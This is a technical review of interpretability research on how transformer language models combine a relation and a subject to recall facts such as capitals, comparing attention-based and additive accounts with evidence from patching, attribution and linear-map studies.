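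Lee and Vijayan also changed the state of the last separator, the final token, in five middle layers. Pushing it along the three best-fitting directions changed the answer in 72 to 100% of capitals prompts in the four models they tested, compared with 0 to 25% for equally large pushes along the three worst-fitting directions. On products and companies, Gemma 3 27B's answer changed in only 9% of prompts with the best-fitting directions and 6% with the worst-fitting ones. The best-fitting directions are therefore usually important for the answer. But Lee and Vijayan counted any change as a success, even to a wrong or meaningless word, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model adds vectors to get from France to Paris.

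### Subject first or relation first

"Subject, then function" is compatible with Agarwal's finding that the relation takes control of the final token well before the answer does, because the two concern different things. Merullo and colleagues observed when the subject becomes the most readable word and when the answer replaces it, while Agarwal measured when a patched state can change which relation the model applies. A state that decodes to "Poland" can also carry the relation in a form that the lens ranks lower or can't read.

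The lens doesn't always show the subject first. Liu and colleagues list the top words at the last relation token, which is also the final token in their prompts. In the middle and late layers, these words are closely related to the relation. Lu and colleagues often found the relation word itself at a middle layer of Llama 3.2 3B.

There is also a logical reason to expect some sign of the relation in the feedforward layer's input. The layer has access only to the state at its own position. If that state contained "Poland" and nothing about the relation, the layer would add the same vector whether the prompt was about Poland's capital or its language. The transplant doesn't need any sign of the relation in the state, because the experimenters have already chosen the vector.

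So the final token may receive the relation first, then the subject through attention heads, and later feedforward layers may use both to produce the answer. Results from two models with 32 layers each are compatible with this order. In Llama 2 7B, Lv and colleagues saw the country arrive at layer 19 and feedforward layers push towards the capital at layers 19 and 22. In Llama-3-8B, Agarwal could transfer the relation best at layer 14 and the donor's answer from about layer 20. The change Agarwal saw around layer 20 could mark the arrival of either "Japan" or "Tokyo".

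This is an inference from separate experiments on different models. None changed the relation at a middle layer of a factual prompt and then recorded whether the late feedforward layers switched from a "capital" step to a "language" step. The closest is Variengien and Winsor's analysis of moved requests. Feedforward contributions in that analysis stayed close to their natural size, but the prompts contained the answers.

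The origin of the relation signal is also uncertain. Lv and colleagues looked for what activates the subject-passing heads on capitals prompts, and found many scattered heads with very small individual effects. They suspect that several routes can substitute for one another. When the country came first, as in "France's capital is", a layer 7 head that attends to "capital" became more important. The country reached the final token two layers later. The account predicts this order, but they didn't test what the layer 7 head contributes.

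This does not all happen in a single layer. Lv and colleagues place the main step in GPT-2 Medium at layer 15, while in the Poland example it occurs at layer 19 of the same model. Hochman and colleagues found that even processing the subject at its own position usually requires several nonadjacent layers.

The account also can't cover every relation. Agarwal's prompts included the languages of countries, and on average across the tasks, the relation took control before the answer did. Yet "country to language" is one of the relations for which Merullo and colleagues saw no sign of the subject at the final token before the answer appeared. Both kinds of prompt may share an early relation code, and feedforward addition may be only one of the ways later layers act on it.

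## How the relation selects the attribute: directed attention or added evidence

When a model processes "The capital of France is", by the middle layers the state at "France" contains many facts about the country, and the state at "is" specifies that the answer should be a capital. There are two main accounts of how the model then produces "Paris". On the query account, which Geva and colleagues proposed, the relation directs attention, so that attention heads move France's capital, rather than its language, to the final token. On the additive account, the relation and the subject act separately. The relation raises the scores of capitals, the subject raises the scores of words connected with France, and "Paris" scores highest because it receives both increases.

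The architecture limits what the query account can mean. When a head h attends to "France" with weight α_h, it adds

c_h = α_h O_h V_h x

to the state at "is", where x is the state at "France" and O_h and V_h are the head's output and value matrices. Training fixes these matrices. The request at "is" can change the weight α_h, but it can't change what the head takes from x. So the relation can't make a single head copy the capital in one prompt and the language in another. It can only make some heads read more from the subject and others less, for example by strengthening a head that copies capitals. (In this prompt x can also differ, because "France" can read "capital". Putting the subject first rules this out.)

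### Extraction events in GPT-2

Geva and colleagues tested whether attention delivers the answer. They applied the model's output step to what each layer's attention adds at the final token, and counted an extraction event when the highest-scoring word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, attention produced at least one event in 68.2% of queries, in about two layers on average, while the feedforward parts produced events in 31.3%. The researchers then repeated the count while stopping the final token from reading certain positions.

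| Positions the final token can't read | Queries with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Non-subject words, except the final token itself | 42.1% |
| Only the final token itself | 39.4% |
| Non-subject words, including the final token itself | 31.5% |
| The subject | 30.2% |
| Everything except the final token itself | 32.9% |
| Everything except the first position | 0% |

Extraction depends about as much on the non-subject words as on the subject. The extraction rate falls to 31.5% when the final token can't attend to the non-subject words, and to 30.2% when it can't attend to the subject. But blocking the non-subject words also stops the final token from attending to itself, which alone lowers the rate to 39.4%. Blocking only the other non-subject words lowers it to 42.1%. In prompts that start with the relation, those words also include the first position, which many heads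 attend to regardless of which token is there.

When the final token can attend only to itself, a third of queries still have an extraction event. A word like "is" can't identify France or its capital, so the information presumably reached the final token at layers where attention wasn't blocked. A lower extraction rate also doesn't mean the model fails to answer. Endy and colleagues found that stopping the final token from attending to itself has little effect on the answer's probability.

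Both accounts predict that blocking the relation words will reduce extraction. On the query account, the heads lose the signal that directs their attention. On the additive account, they lose evidence for capitals that they would have taken directly from the word "capital". The experiment therefore shows that extraction depends on the relation words, but not that those words contribute a compact code.

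Geva and colleagues also showed that attention does more than copy the most prominent fact about the subject. In extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when they decoded the subject's state, but first in the attention output. The relation may not be responsible for this rise, because a head that maps every country to its capital would raise the capital's rank in any prompt about a country. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose matrices map the subject to the answer (the answer was among the top ten words for one of the subject's tokens). In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

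### Adding up two sets of answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) developed the additive account from about 100 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly using Pythia-2.8b. They used direct logit attribution, which applies the unembedding matrix to one component's output to measure how much it directly contributes to each word's score. They also split each attention head's contribution by the token the head read from.

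A head counts as a subject head if it adds more than ten times as much to the correct answer's score through attention to the subject as through attention to the relation words. These heads copy much the same attributes whichever relation is in the prompt. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many answers of the requested kind. Swapping the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes didn't reduce performance on average, so their output doesn't seem to depend on the subject. Mixed heads promote both the subject's attributes and answers of the requested kind. The feedforward layers at the final token also promote answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

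The following sum uses invented numbers to show how this can produce the right answer.

| Contribution to the score | Paris | French | Tokyo | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "France" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If these were the only possible words, softmax would give Paris a probability of 78%, and French and Tokyo about 10% each. With the contribution from "France" alone, Paris and French would tie at 44%. Doubling every number would raise Paris to 96%, so promoting many wrong answers does little harm as long as the right one has a clear lead.

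The account predicts that the other high-scoring words will fit either the subject or the relation, and they often do. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia-2.8b's top three words were France, Belgium and Paris. Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feedforward layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the score.

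Chughtai and colleagues also removed the direct contribution of each group. The table shows how much this increased the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability) for four of the relations.

| Relation | Normal loss | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | Feedforward removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
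| Landmark to country | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Athlete to sport | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Food to main nutrient | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For capitals, removing the relation heads' contribution lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 24% to about 1%. All four groups therefore matter, but their importance differs a lot between relations. The removal affects only what each component adds directly to the scores, and later layers can't respond to it. The figures therefore show what each group normally contributes, not what the model would do without those heads.

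The relation also promotes capitals less specifically than in the invented sum. For "England has the capital city of", the words the feedforward layers promoted most included Budapest and Oslo, but also Birmingham and Manchester. The strongest relation head promoted "city", "metropolitan" and "street" ahead of most names of capitals. This evidence would favour cities over languages, but not London over Manchester. The preference for London has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from subject heads that promote the best-known English city. A country like Australia, whose capital isn't its best-known city, would be a harder test.

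The choice of facts also favours the additive account. Chughtai and colleagues needed answers that were easy to list, so they mostly used categories such as sports, countries and cities. A model can promote a list of sports but not a list of all mothers.

They did find some heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation, as the query account requires. One head attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city. They found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their prompts.

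The separation between subject and relation also weakens in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, a head that attended only to the relation words promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked the relation words from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. The model had therefore already combined some subject and relation information at the relation words.

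### What each account predicts for a moved relation

Both accounts can explain relation transplants. In Agarwal's conflict test, transplanting the final-token state from "The language of Japan is" into the prompt about France's capital makes the model answer "French". On the query account, the transplanted state strengthens heads that copy languages. On the additive account, the state already contains evidence for languages in general. Later heads read "France" and add evidence for both French and Paris, so French gets the highest total.

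The additive explanation works only if most of the relation's evidence arrives before the patched layer and most of the subject's evidence arrives after it. This is plausible in Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers. Of the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues examined, two are in layers 13 and 14, although another is in layer 18. The subject heads are in layers 16 to 22. In the same model, Variengien and Winsor could move questions between stories at layers 15 and 16. Added evidence would also explain why Agarwal's relation directions still work in late layers.

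The accounts differ on whether the relation's effect depends on the subject. If it only adds evidence, the score of answer a is

score(a) = S(a, subject) + R(a, relation)

Changing the relation from language to capital then raises the score for Paris by the same amount in prompts about France and Japan (2 points in the invented example). On the query account, the change should raise that score in prompts about France but have little effect on it in prompts about Japan.

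In Todd and colleagues' results for South Africa, the capitals vector raised "Pretoria" much more than "London". If the vector only added evidence, it would have to favour Pretoria over London by the same margin for every country. That is unlikely, because London is among the top words decoded from the vector. The vector must therefore have increased the influence of "South Africa" on the answer. But it raised other South African cities nearly as much as Pretoria, so it mostly promoted the country's cities in general rather than its capital.

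This is evidence against a purely additive account, at least for a prompt that contains only a country's name. It doesn't show that attention produces the interaction, because a feedforward layer can also combine "capital" and "South Africa" once both are at the final token. The layer's output isn't the sum of its responses to each.

Directing attention also wasn't enough in Variengien and Winsor's stories. Forcing the heads to attend as they would for the donor's question had much less effect than moving the request itself, so the request must also affect what happens after the heads have attended to the story.

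### "Say a capital" and "opposite"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied relations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger production model. They trained a replacement for its feedforward layers, with 30 million features that often have a recognisable meaning. They used the replacement to trace which features promote which others, then tested the resulting diagrams by changing those features in the original model.

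One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the diagram, "capital" features activate a group that the researchers call "say a capital", and "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin". The interventions mostly agreed with the diagram:

| Change to the features | Effect |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
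| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

This looks a lot like the additive account, because the relation and the subject have separate effects, and "say a capital" favours a kind of answer without specifying the state. However, the diagram takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it wouldn't show whether the "capital" features also directed attention. Inhibiting a feature here also means setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger change than removing it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

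The additive account has more trouble with antonyms. Almost any adjective can be the antonym of something, so "opposite of" can't promote a useful list of answers. "Small" is associated with "large", but also with "little" and "tiny", and adding general evidence for adjectives wouldn't favour "large" over these synonyms.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. At the final token, they found a group of antonym features in the middle layers. They suppressed these features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the antonym of "hot" in each language.

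The swap set the synonym features to six times their strength in an ordinary synonym prompt, though the answer changed at about four times. Both strengths are well outside the normal range, so it's hard to say how much these features contribute without the intervention. The vectors that activate the synonym and antonym features have positive inner products with each other, so the two groups aren't simply opposite directions. This makes it less likely that the swap worked by reversing a single scale from "same" to "opposite".

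The antonym features seemed to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the diagrams couldn't show. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. If each state is a sum of features, a head's attention score before softmax is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ qᵢᵀ W kⱼ

where qᵢ is a feature at the final token, kⱼ is a feature at the position it reads, and W combines the head's query and key matrices.

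In the French version of the prompt, a small set of heads carried the change from "small" to "large". Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side sharply reduced the prediction of *grand*, and the model began to predict *petit* itself and then synonyms such as *peu* and *faible*. Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

This is probably the clearest evidence for the query account, because the intervention acts on the relation's contribution to the heads' queries. It also fits the limit set by the fixed matrices, since the heads could always convert a word into its opposite when they attend to it, and the "opposite" features would determine whether they attend to it. But the evidence is from one prompt, and antonyms are a case where adding evidence is unlikely to work. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*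 (2026) gives a similar analysis for other tasks, including picking out items of a requested category from a list, but the answers to those tasks are in the prompt.

### Which heads read the subject

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) tests the query account on facts that change over time. Its prompts, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", put the relation after the subject, so the subject's state can't contain the relation. The study uses four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and includes five completed examples with each prompt.

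For each head in a layer, they calculated its share of the layer's total attention from the final token to the subject:

π_h = α_h / (α₁ + … + α_H)

They then changed either the relation or the year and measured how far the shares moved. In all four models, changing the relation moved the shares much more than changing the year did. Because the shares are fractions of the total, they ignore changes in how much the layer as a whole reads from the subject. They capture only how that reading is divided among the heads, which the relation has to change if it selects the attribute through attention.

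To check whether this affects the answer, they selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, without looking at the answers. On other prompts, they removed only what these heads took from the subject's last token and counted how often the correct answer stopped being the model's top prediction. As controls, they removed the same kind of contribution from year-sensitive heads and from random heads with contributions of similar size. They conclude that the relation-sensitive heads causally support the prediction.

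Such heads could matter only because they supply facts about the subject, which the additive account also requires. To show that the change in attention selects the attribute, one would have to give the heads the attention weights from another relation's prompt and see whether the answer changes to fit that relation.

Chughtai and colleagues rarely found relation-dependent attention, but they examined individual heads with large direct effects on the answer. Niwa and colleagues later measured changes across all heads in newer and larger models. Many small shifts in attention could add up to a substantial change without any single head standing out.

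The year acts partly by addition. It changes the subject's state, and replacing that state in the 2010 prompt with the one from the 2020 prompt raises the score of Juventus and lowers that of Real Madrid. The final token also receives information directly from the year, which upper feedforward layers convert into a higher score for the correct team. The two contributions add up, and most queries use both. Directed attention and added evidence can therefore operate in the same prompt.

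### A linear map for each relation

A different approach is to ask what the whole read-out computes, without identifying the heads that carry it out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated it with the formula

o ≈ βW_r s + b_r

where s is the subject's state at a middle layer and o is the final state from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W_r and the vector b_r are the same for every subject but differ between relations.

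To find W_r for capitals, the researchers ran the model on eight countries and calculated how each number in o would respond to a tiny change in each number in s. They averaged these responses and calculated b_r so that the formula fitted the examples. The factor β corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the changes. They then applied the formula to a new country, decoded the result and checked whether it gave the same first token as the model.

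The formula makes it possible to state the two accounts more exactly. If the relation changes how much each head reads from the subject, the combined effect of the heads is

W_r = α₁(r) O₁V₁ + … + α_H(r) O_HV_H

If the attention weights depend on the relation, the relation selects the attribute by changing the matrix applied to the subject representation s (ignoring normalisation and any later processing). If they don't, every relation has the same matrix W, and only the added term b_r differs. The scores computed from Ws + b_r are then the sum of a contribution from the subject and one from the relation, as on the additive account.

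Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model's predictions for more than half of the subjects. It was more accurate than s + b_r, which treats the relation as just an offset. Merullo and colleagues looked for this kind of offset in feedforward layers. So the matrix is important, but this comparison doesn't fully test the additive account, which allows any matrix as long as all relations share it.

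Hernandez and colleagues found that none of the linear methods they tried worked well for some relations. For companies and their CEOs, no method matched GPT-J's answers in more than 6% of cases, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The worst results were mostly for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't represent so many possible answers linearly at one layer. Popovič and Färber found a related pattern in their probes, where the narrowness of a relation's range of answers predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads. The model probably needs several steps to recall a CEO, but neither account describes them.

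The researchers also used the formula in reverse, to calculate a change to the subject's state that should produce another answer:

Δs = W_r⁺(o′ − o)

where o is the original final state, o′ is the final state for a different subject, and W_r⁺ is an approximate inverse of W_r. For example, they calculated the change to "Miles Davis" that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", the answer for Cat Stevens. On the relations they examined closely, the edit worked about as well as replacing the whole state with Cat Stevens's. Edits also worked best for the relations where the formula predicted the model well (a correlation of 0.84).

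This is good evidence that the formula captures something the model uses, although the researchers chose the best layer and the rank of the inverse separately for each relation. But the edit changes only the subject, not the relation. The prompts used to estimate W_r already contain the relation, so the method describes the read-out that a request produces but not how the request produces it.

The same formula can reveal facts that the model doesn't output. In one test, the prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence again. On nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. Applying the formula to the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. The state at "England" still encoded London, so the false statements must have affected the read-out more than they affected the stored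 fact.

### Redundancy and what would show necessity

Even a correct account of the read-out may describe only one of several routes a model can use. Hochman and colleagues measured this redundancy while searching for the smallest sets of layers that must process a subject. To test a set on "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave all layers outside the set, up to its last layer, the state for another person, such as Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German".

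| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a different set that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the model's usual set | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the alternative set | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average last layer of the usual set | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer of the alternative set | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Facts for which a mixture of the two sets works | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The search extends a set one layer at a time and doesn't try every combination, so it probably missed some alternatives. It's unclear whether the model uses these alternatives in an ordinary run, since they appear when an experimenter disrupts the usual route and could be leftovers from training. The sets also concern the subject, not the relation code, so they don't show that requests have as many routes to the answer as subjects do.

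However, some direct evidence suggests that attention is redundant. In another of Kamath and colleagues' prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to repeat the name Sally after "Aunt". To stop the model from doing this, they had to change between 3 and 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to Sally, a later one starts.

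Removing a single head or route can therefore have little effect even if the relation is essential. To show that a model needs the relation code for "The capital of France is", an experimenter would have to remove what distinguishes "capital" from other relations in the state at "is", and then prevent later layers from replacing it. This requires blocking the direct route from "capital" and keeping the relation out of the state at "France". The model should then stop answering "Paris" but still give an answer connected with France. Removing the same information from "The language of France is" should leave "French" unchanged, and restoring it in the original prompt should bring back "Paris". These results would also have to hold for individual prompts, not just on average.

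Two narrower removals could then distinguish between the accounts. One would remove the relation from the heads' queries but leave it in the running sum, where it could still add evidence for capitals. The other would cancel that evidence but leave the queries intact. If the model still answers "Paris" after either removal alone but not after both together, it needs the relation code but can use it through either route alone.
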